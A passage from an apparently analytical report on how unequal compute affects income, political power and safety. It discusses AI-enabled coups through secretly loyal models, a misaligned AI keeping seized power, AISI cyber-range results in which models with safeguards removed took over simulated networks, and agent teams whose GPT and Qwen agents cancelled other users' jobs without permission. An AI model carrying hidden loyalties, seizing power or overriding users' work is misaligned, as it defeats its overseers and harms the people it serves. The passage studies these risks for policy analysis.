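
How much people gain depends on whether they receive a fixed amount of compute or a fixed percentage of the stock. Suppose the stock reaches 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second and everyone gets 10¹⁶, one brain's worth. Each person's allotment would be worth as much as a worker's wage in Restrepo's model, but all the allotments together would be only 1 percent of the stock, and that percentage would keep falling as the stock grew. If people instead shared 10 percent of the stock equally, each would have 10¹⁷, worth ten times the wage, and the amount would grow with the economy.

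A 10 percent tax on compute income, paid out equally, would give people the same money as that 10 percent share of the stock, but less control. People who hold shares or computing time have something to bargain with if the government reverses the policy, and computing time is especially useful if owners refuse to rent to certain customers. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) also favours spreading ownership. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money and for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public.

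Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, since high pay would no longer be needed to encourage hard work. Irwin and colleagues fear that governments living on AI revenue would neglect their citizens, as some oil-rich states have done, and they want a tax on AI tokens in place before governments stop depending on workers.

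## Strategic arguments: compute held by a few and compute held by many

If compute comes to do most of an economy's work, its holders may gain political power as well as income. No country has yet gone through such a change, so writers reason from incentives and from precedents such as coups and nuclear weapons. Some fear that a few holders of compute could rule without anyone else's consent, while others fear that wide access would give the means of mass destruction to someone willing to use them.

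### Ruling without other people's cooperation

The argument against concentrating compute has four premises. First, an actor with more chips can run more copies of a capable model, and so has more AI labour. Second, AI labour can replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation rulers and company heads now need. Third, those people sometimes refuse to cooperate, which limits what leaders can do. Fourth, a few actors hold most of the compute. If all four are true, a small group could eventually do things that would fail today because too many people would refuse to help.

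Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, apply this reasoning to attempts to seize control of a state. A coup needs soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the government running afterwards. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways advanced AI could remove that need. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. Someone at an AI developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that armies and ministries then adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

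Of these, only exclusive access depends directly on holding a lot of compute. A president could fill an army with loyal AI systems that run on rented chips. A model with a secret loyalty would be just as dangerous on chips its victims owned. Spreading chips among many owners would therefore not help if they all ran the same compromised model.

The premise about replacing people is weakest where power depends on physical force. At the earlier rough ratio of 15 digital workers per H100e, about 67,000 H100e would supply one million workers, equal in number to an army of one million soldiers. OpenAI had 26 times that much compute at the end of 2025. But digital workers could not guard a building or arrest a minister, though robots might eventually do so. Until then, AI could reduce the number of people a leader needs, perhaps leaving only a small, loyal armed force, but the leader would still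 depend on some people.

In the extreme case, one actor would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all others combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that a project with a small head start could leave everyone else far behind.

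Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published in August 2026, includes a version of this scenario. A self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt and so outweigh everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's compute. That fraction would be surprisingly small. An actor with a share f of the world's chips would exceed the rest combined when

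100f > 1 − f

which is true for any share above about 1 percent. If 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, 1 percent was 160,000, and each of the five largest developers had several times that.

The scenario depends on a sudden hundredfold gain that nobody else can copy. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. AI has advanced quickly since then, which weakens the case for expecting slow progress in general. But several developers have advanced at a similar pace, and a decisive advantage would require one of them to get far ahead of the others.

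An attempt to take over with AI could also end with the AI in power, which would be worse for everyone. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control those systems. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, could then keep the power.

Concentrated compute can give a company power over people without a coup. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this private governance, because a company's contracts and technical choices come to work like public rules. He holds that concentration alone does not violate anyone's rights. He considers the risk to human rights greatest when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, it makes decisions out of public view,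 and nobody can effectively review them. This argument needs much weaker assumptions than the one about coups, since cloud companies already decide who may rent their chips and on what terms.

### Customers, governments and rival coalitions

One reply to these fears is that the companies that own chips are often not the ones using them. Amazon owns many of the chips that run Anthropic's models, and it would have to break a contract and cut off a major customer to use them for a plot. Because control is divided, more people would have to take part or stay silent. This offers less protection against a company such as Google, which owns chips, develops models and uses both itself. In an emergency, whoever operates the machines could also act long before a court enforced a contract.

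Governments are a stronger check on companies, because the government of the country where a data centre is located can cut off its electricity. A company without armed forces would struggle to resist. But the government has to notice the danger in time, and if it seizes the data centre, it gains control of the compute, which would be dangerous if the head of government were planning to seize power.

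Rivals could also combine against a leader. Google, the largest owner, had a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about 11 percent of the running chips, so nobody was close to having as many chips as everyone else combined.

Better methods could close that gap. If OpenAI's methods became about eight times as efficient as everyone else's, its effective compute would equal theirs. This would require an 11-month lead in methods at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year, or a three-year lead at a twofold gain, the low end of its range. The comparison is crude, because an eightfold gain in training efficiency does not let a developer run eight times as many copies, and the rest of the world also has armies, factories and laws. Still, it suggests that secret methods could matter as much as the distribution of chips.

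### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument against spreading dangerous capabilities also comes from Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the discovery secret for long or confiscated all the glass and batteries. Among the millions of people able to make a bomb, some would have used one out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom regards it as luck that a real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

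Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

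The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. Suppose five moderately skilled people need a year to carry out one attack. If they use a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they use a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation might last only a few years. Cheap compute would make civilisation vulnerable in this way if it let small groups obtain such a pathogen.

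Even if only a few actors hold compute, they may have strong incentives to cause destruction. Bostrom gives the example of a nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first survives and the other side is destroyed, so each government might attack simply because it fears that the other will. He notes that a handful of actors able to launch such a strike would be less alarming if only one in a million of them would choose to do so. We therefore can't judge much about the risk from the number of holders until we know what pressures they face.

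Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* stresses that Bostrom's case for mass surveillance is also conditional, and that he makes its strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom also suggests narrower protections, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everyone own a DNA synthesis machine. Cloud computing already works somewhat like this, since millions of people can use a model while a few providers keep the chips, watch for misuse and close accounts. This limits the danger from users by giving more power to providers, which is what critics of concentration fear.

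### Five actors or 5,000

A simple calculation shows why the number of holders might matter so much. If each of n actors has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each actor poses a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, five actors produce a combined yearly risk of 0.5 percent and 5,000 produce a risk of 99 percent. Over a century, the risk from five actors is still 39 percent, so keeping the number low mostly delays the harm unless someone also reduces the risk from each actor.

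The calculation assumes that the actors' risks are independent, but they may all depend on whether the technology can cause a catastrophe at all. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it can, and that if it can, each actor has a 10 percent chance of causing one. Each actor's overall risk is still 0.1 percent, but the total risk with 5,000 actors is now only 1 percent, because there is a 99 percent chance that no number of actors could cause a catastrophe.

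| Assumption | Yearly risk with 5 actors | Yearly risk with 5,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chance of 0.1% each | 0.5% | 99% |
| 1% chance that the danger is real, then 10% each | 0.4% | 1% |
| Independent chance of 0.1% each, with defences that stop 99% of attempts | 0.005% | 4.9% |

Actors are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. A company with a million chips can probably do more harm than a person with eight, and a race may push it to take more risks. If rivalry raised the yearly chance to 5 percent for each of five large actors, the total would be 23 percent. If 5,000 small actors each had a one-in-a-million chance, the total would be 0.5 percent, the same as for five actors at 0.1 percent each. Under these assumptions, many small holders would be much safer than five large ones racing each other.

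Defence makes a large difference, as the last row of the table shows. But an annual risk of 4.9 percent still adds up to 39 percent over a decade, so defences against 5,000 actors would have to be extremely reliable. Wider access may help defence by letting more people find and repair software flaws. But a vaccine takes time to test, produce and distribute even after someone has designed it, and the access effect limits the time available to prepare.

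### How a lead affects caution

Developers who fear losing a race may take fewer precautions, so the risk depends on the size of the leader's advantage as well as the number of competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

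Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also its chance of success if it wins. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. It therefore gains by overtaking only if

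s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ ÷ e

The leader can keep its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), up to a maximum of 1, without provoking a challenge. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

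| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams. Surprisingly, it also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and the maximum capability is 6, so that capability matters far more than cutting corners, going from two teams to five at an enmity of 0.5 lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

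Since compute is a major source of capability, a developer with more of it than its rivals may have room to be careful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts at the end of 2025, so in this model neither would have much room for caution. Zuckerberg makes much the same argument in Meta's manifesto. He warns that delaying American releases by even a month could give foreign developers the lead, but accepts that a lead of more than a few months might leave time for safer solutions.

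A bigger lead could also make enmity worse, because the losers have more to fear if the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A lead of 0.5 allows complete safety at an enmity of 0.5, but if enmity rises to 1 at the same lead, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Any working AI also counts as a success in the model, even if the winner uses it to seize power. The model therefore supports unequal compute only as a protection against accidents, and only if the leader uses its advantage to be more cautious.

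### Spare hardware at the moment of a breakthrough

The number of actors who can compete also depends on how much compute is available when someone discovers how to build a powerful AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) responds to forecasters who had expected human-level AI to follow soon after cheap, brain-scale hardware. According to the summary of this reply in *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 had not improved AI nearly as much, so progress might instead depend on rare insights and slow experiments.

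If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about as many chips as the richest project can afford. There will be few spare chips to run more copies, and progress will be limited by the growth of hardware. If software is the limit, chips will keep getting cheaper while researchers search for the missing idea. Once they find it, there will be far more hardware than one copy needs. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, would allow a very sudden jump in the amount of AI labour.

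For example, suppose running the first such AI takes a million H100e. At the end of 2025, only about four developers could have run one copy. If it takes 100 H100e instead, a company with 1,000 could run ten copies, and OpenAI could run about 17,000. An overhang therefore lets many more actors run such an AI, but the largest holders can still run far more copies. A small group might make the discovery, but the largest holders would gain most from copying, buying or stealing it.

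A leak would be especially dangerous under an overhang, because thousands of actors could become capable at once, with no time to prepare. Sandberg warns that a sudden jump would strongly favor whoever moves first and tempt developers to neglect safety. He sees few good remedies, since people have little reason to prepare for a breakthrough they consider unlikely, and hardly anyone would want to slow hardware progress. A pause in AI research might even increase the overhang if factories kept making chips.

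Scaling laws make hardware look more important now than it did in 2010. Hardware can also be scarce while a model is being trained and plentiful afterward. Training may require most of a developer's chips, but those chips can run many copies of the model as soon as training ends.

### Fair shares of a scarce resource

People may also object to unequal compute as unfair, even if it never causes a catastrophe. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who did nothing to develop them. They begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s, the Chamberlen family in London developed forceps that made difficult births much safer, then kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959, Volvo let its competitors use its new seat belt for free, and the design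 has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five reasons for their claim:

- Human rights include access to essential goods, which may require technology.
- Technology creates a chance to do a great deal of good.
- Nobody deserves to be worse off because of where they were born.
- Inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have created.
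- Unjust global economic rules have contributed to poverty.

They do not think any single reason is enough in every case. The human rights argument, for instance, applies most clearly when a technology is the only way to meet an urgent need, and they accept that most uses of AI may not yet meet this condition. The argument also leaves unclear whether states or companies have the duty to help, and it is weaker once people's basic needs are met. The other arguments are meant to cover some of these gaps.

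Compute is harder to share than a seat belt design, because compute used by one party is unavailable to others. A duty to publish methods or models therefore burdens a company less than a duty to give away compute, unless publication helps its rivals or endangers people.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish this claim about benefits from a right to help govern a technology. A few companies could in principle satisfy the claim by giving everyone good free services while keeping all their chips. Anyone who objects to that arrangement needs a further argument about power, such as Marciniak's.

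Compute can also create problems for people who gain little from it. Marciniak reports that scarce grid capacity has been linked to housing delays in parts of London where data centres compete for electricity. A Chilean environmental court required the assessment of a data centre at Cerrillos, in Santiago, to cover climate effects. Spreading data centres across more countries would share revenue and control more widely, but it would also spread these local problems.

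### Digital minds

Some philosophers think that future computer systems could be conscious and that their welfare would then matter for its own sake. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines how such minds would differ from people. Anyone with enough hardware could copy them in moments. An operator could also delete a mind and immediately replace it with a newer version, so commercial pressure might lead to enormous numbers of very short lives.

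The hardware would also determine how fast these minds live. If one mind needed 10¹⁶ operations per second, the middle estimate for a human brain in the earlier discussion of wages, a million H100e could run 100,000 minds at human speed. At least at first, doubling the speed would take roughly twice the hardware, so the same chips could instead run 100 minds a thousand times faster. Either option would produce 100,000 years of experience per calendar year, and the operator would choose between them and decide what those years were like.

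Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have very strong moral claims to resources. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as many months of life. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the argument confuses the possibility that one digital mind might benefit from resources more than any person could with the possibility that many ordinary minds might together outweigh humanity. Large numbers alone are enough to make digital minds' claims important for the distribution of compute.

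*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that someone would create digital minds by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Respondents expected companies to lead production in the first decade, mostly in a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China. The median forecast was that within five years of the first one, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. At ten H100e per mind, that would take about 500 times the world's 2025 stock of AI chips. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

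Concentrated compute would let a few companies decide how almost all digital minds live, so a single careless policy could affect billions of them. But regulators would have only a few places to inspect. If millions of people could run such minds at home, no single policy could harm them all, but some owners would probably be cruel and inspectors would rarely find out. The choice is harder because respondents to the survey disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall.

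### Zuckerberg's manifesto and Goodman's reply

Zuckerberg makes the most prominent recent case for wide distribution in Meta's manifesto. He argues that safety depends on a balance of power, because people disagree about values and no single superintelligence could serve them all. He says that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases without deserving to, but he expects trials to be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He reasons the same way about cybersecurity, where widely available AI would help people repair every system. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he is more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks that others discuss.

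Zuckerberg plans for Meta to offer free AI agents to billions of people and auction extra compute. He also promises to release open-weight models again and to give Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria for new models. He wants developers to protect against misuse by giving the government early versions of their models, so it can secure critical systems before release. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company.

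The lawyer example assumes that access to the same model makes people roughly equal. But Zuckerberg says elsewhere in the manifesto that police and armies will stay ahead of criminals because having more compute will let them get more intelligence from the same models. By that reasoning, a rich litigant with a thousand times as much compute would still beat a poor one. An auction would not correct this, since it gives compute to people able and willing to pay.

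Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, objects that Zuckerberg wants to distribute models and applications while a few companies keep the machines. Those companies would decide how much compute goes to the public, and people would have to trust them. She writes that the four hyperscalers other than Meta own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, but that figure includes Meta. Without Meta, their share is about 60 percent, which hardly affects her argument.

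Zuckerberg thinks AI developers must devote some of their compute to self-improving AI to stay competitive, while most of the world's intelligence should serve people's own goals. This division may be difficult to achieve. If a company gave a tenth of its chips to self-improvement and those chips became 100 times as productive, they would supply 92 percent of its effective compute. To restore the balance, the company would have to quickly extend the improvement to the chips that serve the public.

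Goodman proposes treating compute more like a railway or telephone network. Common-carrier rules would require owners to serve customers without discrimination, and interconnection rules would make it easier to combine services from different providers. This would help a university or competing developer that an owner refuses to serve, but not one that cannot afford the price. It could also conflict with Bostrom's idea of closely monitored providers, who need to turn dangerous customers away. A law could allow refusals for published safety reasons and let customers appeal, though somebody would still have to judge which reasons are genuine.

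### Observations that would favour each side

The case against concentration would become much stronger if a government replaced most of an army or ministry with AI and then carried out an order that its staff had previously refused. A hidden loyalty in a widely used model would also strengthen the case, though it would be as much a reason for better audits as for spreading chips. Other warning signs would be if a developer kept a much better model for its own use, or if one developer's share of running compute rose from about a tenth towards half. Fears of a decisive advantage would look less justified if rivals kept matching each breakthrough within months and governments could still make the largest companies obey.

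The case against wide distribution would be stronger if small groups with modest compute began causing harm that once required a state, especially if defenders had already had a better model for months and still failed to stop them. Trials of whether AI helps novices carry out dangerous laboratory work provide some early evidence. Fogelson and colleagues expect bounded capabilities to spread to many developers. If such a capability is enough to cause serious harm, limiting the largest clusters will not prevent that harm for long.

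Cybersecurity will probably provide the earliest useful evidence, because attacks are common enough to count. If successful attacks become rarer as more people gain access to strong models, Zuckerberg's view of defence will be more plausible, at least for software. Coups and engineered pandemics are too rare for such a test, and waiting for enough cases would mean suffering the harms the evidence was meant to help prevent.

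## Controlled experiments with unequal computing power and unequal access

Researchers have given some players, negotiators or students more compute or better AI than others and compared the results. More compute improved play in board games and progress in simulated cyberattacks. People with a weaker AI agent got somewhat worse deals. When everyone in a group had access to the same AI, some people still gained much more from it than others.

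### Games and simulated cyberattacks

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. The programs all learned by the same method but differed in size and length of training, and so in training compute. Jones saved copies at many stages of training and had each pair of copies play 1,024 games. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two-thirds of the games.

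A simple lottery gives the same result. If each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, a player with two draws beats a player with one two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that more compute might give a Hex program a larger pool of strategies to pick from, but accepts that the match could be a coincidence.

Compute has a weaker effect in some other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago. In all three games, strength rises roughly as compute to some power α, so a player with k times its opponent's compute should win with probability

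k^α ÷ (k^α + 1)

The exponent is about 1.3 for Hex. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025) gives about 0.55 for the other two games and warns that the pattern may not hold for chess or Go.

| Compute relative to the opponent | Chance of winning at Hex | Chance of winning at Connect Four or Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 71% | 59% |
| 10 times | 95% | 78% |
| 100 times | 99.7% | 93% |

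The advantage of having more compute disappears once both players play perfectly. On a nine-by-nine Hex board, a program could learn perfect play in under three hours on one gaming graphics card, and more compute didn't help after that. But each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The player with more compute therefore keeps an advantage only in games that the other player cannot yet play perfectly.

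Jones also found that training compute can replace compute used during play. A program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much during a game to play equally well. Someone who can download a well-trained model may therefore need far fewer chips to get the same performance than someone with a poorly trained one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run similar comparisons with today's AI agents by varying how many tokens an agent can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software engineering tests by about 25 percent. On a set of short cybersecurity tasks, the best models with 2.5 million tokens had an 80 percent success rate on work that takes a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success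 rate on work that takes a person about 14 hours.

Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so an actor with both the newest model and a large budget has a double advantage. On a health benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. Scores can also level off because of the test itself. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that some test rules leave a model no way to use a larger budget.

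AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on a 32-step attack in one of these ranges. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Giving a model ten times as many tokens improved its result by at most 59 percent. Eighteen months of model development therefore improved results much more than a tenfold increase in tokens did, although that development also used a great deal of compute.

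AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The last two are open-weight models, and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5. At these prices, almost any organisation can afford one attempt, and a large compute budget matters mainly to someone who wants to make thousands of attempts.

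AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a small company network with stronger protections and no planted way in. In December 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run cost about $50, and AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

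A real attack would be harder than this experiment, in which AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models more access than intended, and nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security also notes that few organisations today have a network as small and self-contained as this one.

The safeguards matter most for unequal access, because someone with $168 can't buy this attack unless OpenAI lets them use the model without its protections. That control may not last long. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027.

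A cyber range also tests only the attacker. In Hex, both players had compute, so Jones could measure the effect of a relative advantage. AISI's results show what an attacker can do with a given compute budget against a network that doesn't respond, but not what happens when the defender has ten times as much compute as the attacker.

### Deals made by stronger and weaker agents

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, give a name to the differences in power and outcomes that arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or agents of unequal quality and number. They divide agentic inequality into three dimensions:

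- Availability is whether a person can get and use an agent at all, which depends on price, regulation, language and digital skills.
- Quality includes how well an agent reasons, its speed and reliability, the software it can connect to, and its disposition. An aggressive agent might do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.
- Quantity is how many agents a person can run at once.

Compute affects the price of agents, how good they are and how many a person can run. Several weaker agents may sometimes outperform one stronger agent, but adding more nearly identical agents soon achieves little. Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier technologies because people can delegate whole tasks to many of them, and because one person's agents may compete directly with another's.

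In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic tested the effect of model quality in a market for its employees' unwanted belongings. Each of 69 volunteers told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and received a $100 budget. Their Claude agents then listed the items, bargained and closed deals without consulting the volunteers again.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods according to the results of one of the all-Opus markets, but learned which market this was only after rating the outcomes of all four.

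The table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
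| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a person 12 or 13 percent per deal. The effect on the number of deals was larger, since two fewer is a big drop when the average participant made between five and six across the four markets. The price difference only moved money from one colleague to another, whereas a missed deal may have left both worse off.

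People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a 1-to-7 scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction ratings also showed no clear difference. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them ranked Opus's results higher, while 11 ranked Haiku's higher. With so few people, this split could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real preference for Opus.

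Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so participants could not easily make up for a weaker model with better instructions. However, participants chose their own instructions, and Anthropic mentions a study by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) in which people's prompts did affect their agents' performance.

These were friendly trades between colleagues at one company, using two of that company's own models. Anthropic notes that Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about model size and bargaining. The gap might be wider in a market where firms design their agents to exploit weaker ones. It might also matter less than the inequalities people already face. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that online platforms have tremendous power over their users, and that agents working for those users could reduce that power.

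Giving everyone an equally good agent does not guarantee a good result for the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios involving a shared resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a group food order.

In 25 of the scenarios, the shared resource was compute. Researchers had a fixed overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. In one case, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but their budget was 100 million. The agents had to work out which jobs mattered most from what their users had told them. On average, an Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent if they could message each other and 7 percent if they couldn't.

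Large teams often failed because most of their members did nothing. When teams using Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents using GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, but that would not help a user whose job was cancelled.

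Simple changes closed much of the gap. Adding an agent to direct the others, with instructions to rank jobs by value, let teams serving four or eight users outperform the coordinator. In the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent.

The token scenarios come close to directly testing whether it matters who directs a given amount of compute. The total was the same each time, but the group got about twice as much value from it when one agent decided how to use it. The coordinator's task was to serve all the users, and Paliskara and colleagues did not test one that kept part of the budget for itself, so their results don't show that one owner would be better for everyone. They are better evidence for shared rules than for concentrated ownership.

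### Equal access and unequal benefit

From October to December 2025, Google ran a trial of its Gemini model in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes were randomly assigned to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, following a lesson their teacher had prepared. Teachers in the other classes received the same training but taught as usual.

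An outside organisation tested the students before and after. Those in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true average effect could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

Students who started out stronger benefited more, by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation they were ahead. If the average effect applies to an average student, the benefit at different starting levels was roughly as follows.

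| Starting level | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.26 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.45 |

The gap between the stronger and the weaker student therefore grew by about 0.4 standard deviations in eight weeks, even though both had the same model and roughly the same time with it. Google suspects that motivation, reading ability and digital skills held some students back. Sharing may also have contributed, if the more confident student in a pair tended to take over.

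The same trial could also be evidence that AI reduces inequality. Google puts the average gain at more than a year of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. If students in richer countries gained less from similar tools, access to AI would narrow the gap between countries while widening the gap within each classroom.

Studies of workers often find the opposite. Sharp and colleagues cite several, including work by Noy and Zhang (2023) and by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff. This may be because an inexperienced worker can use an AI's answer directly, whereas a student has to understand it. But results at work also depend on what people already know, and Sharp and colleagues cite Otis and colleagues (2026) on how unevenly people hold the skills needed to turn an agent's output into something valuable.

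They also doubt that less experienced staff would keep this benefit if agents that do whole jobs replaced tools that help workers. A user's skill may then matter less, and users would differ mainly in the quality of their agents and how many they can run. Compute would therefore matter more than it did in these studies.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

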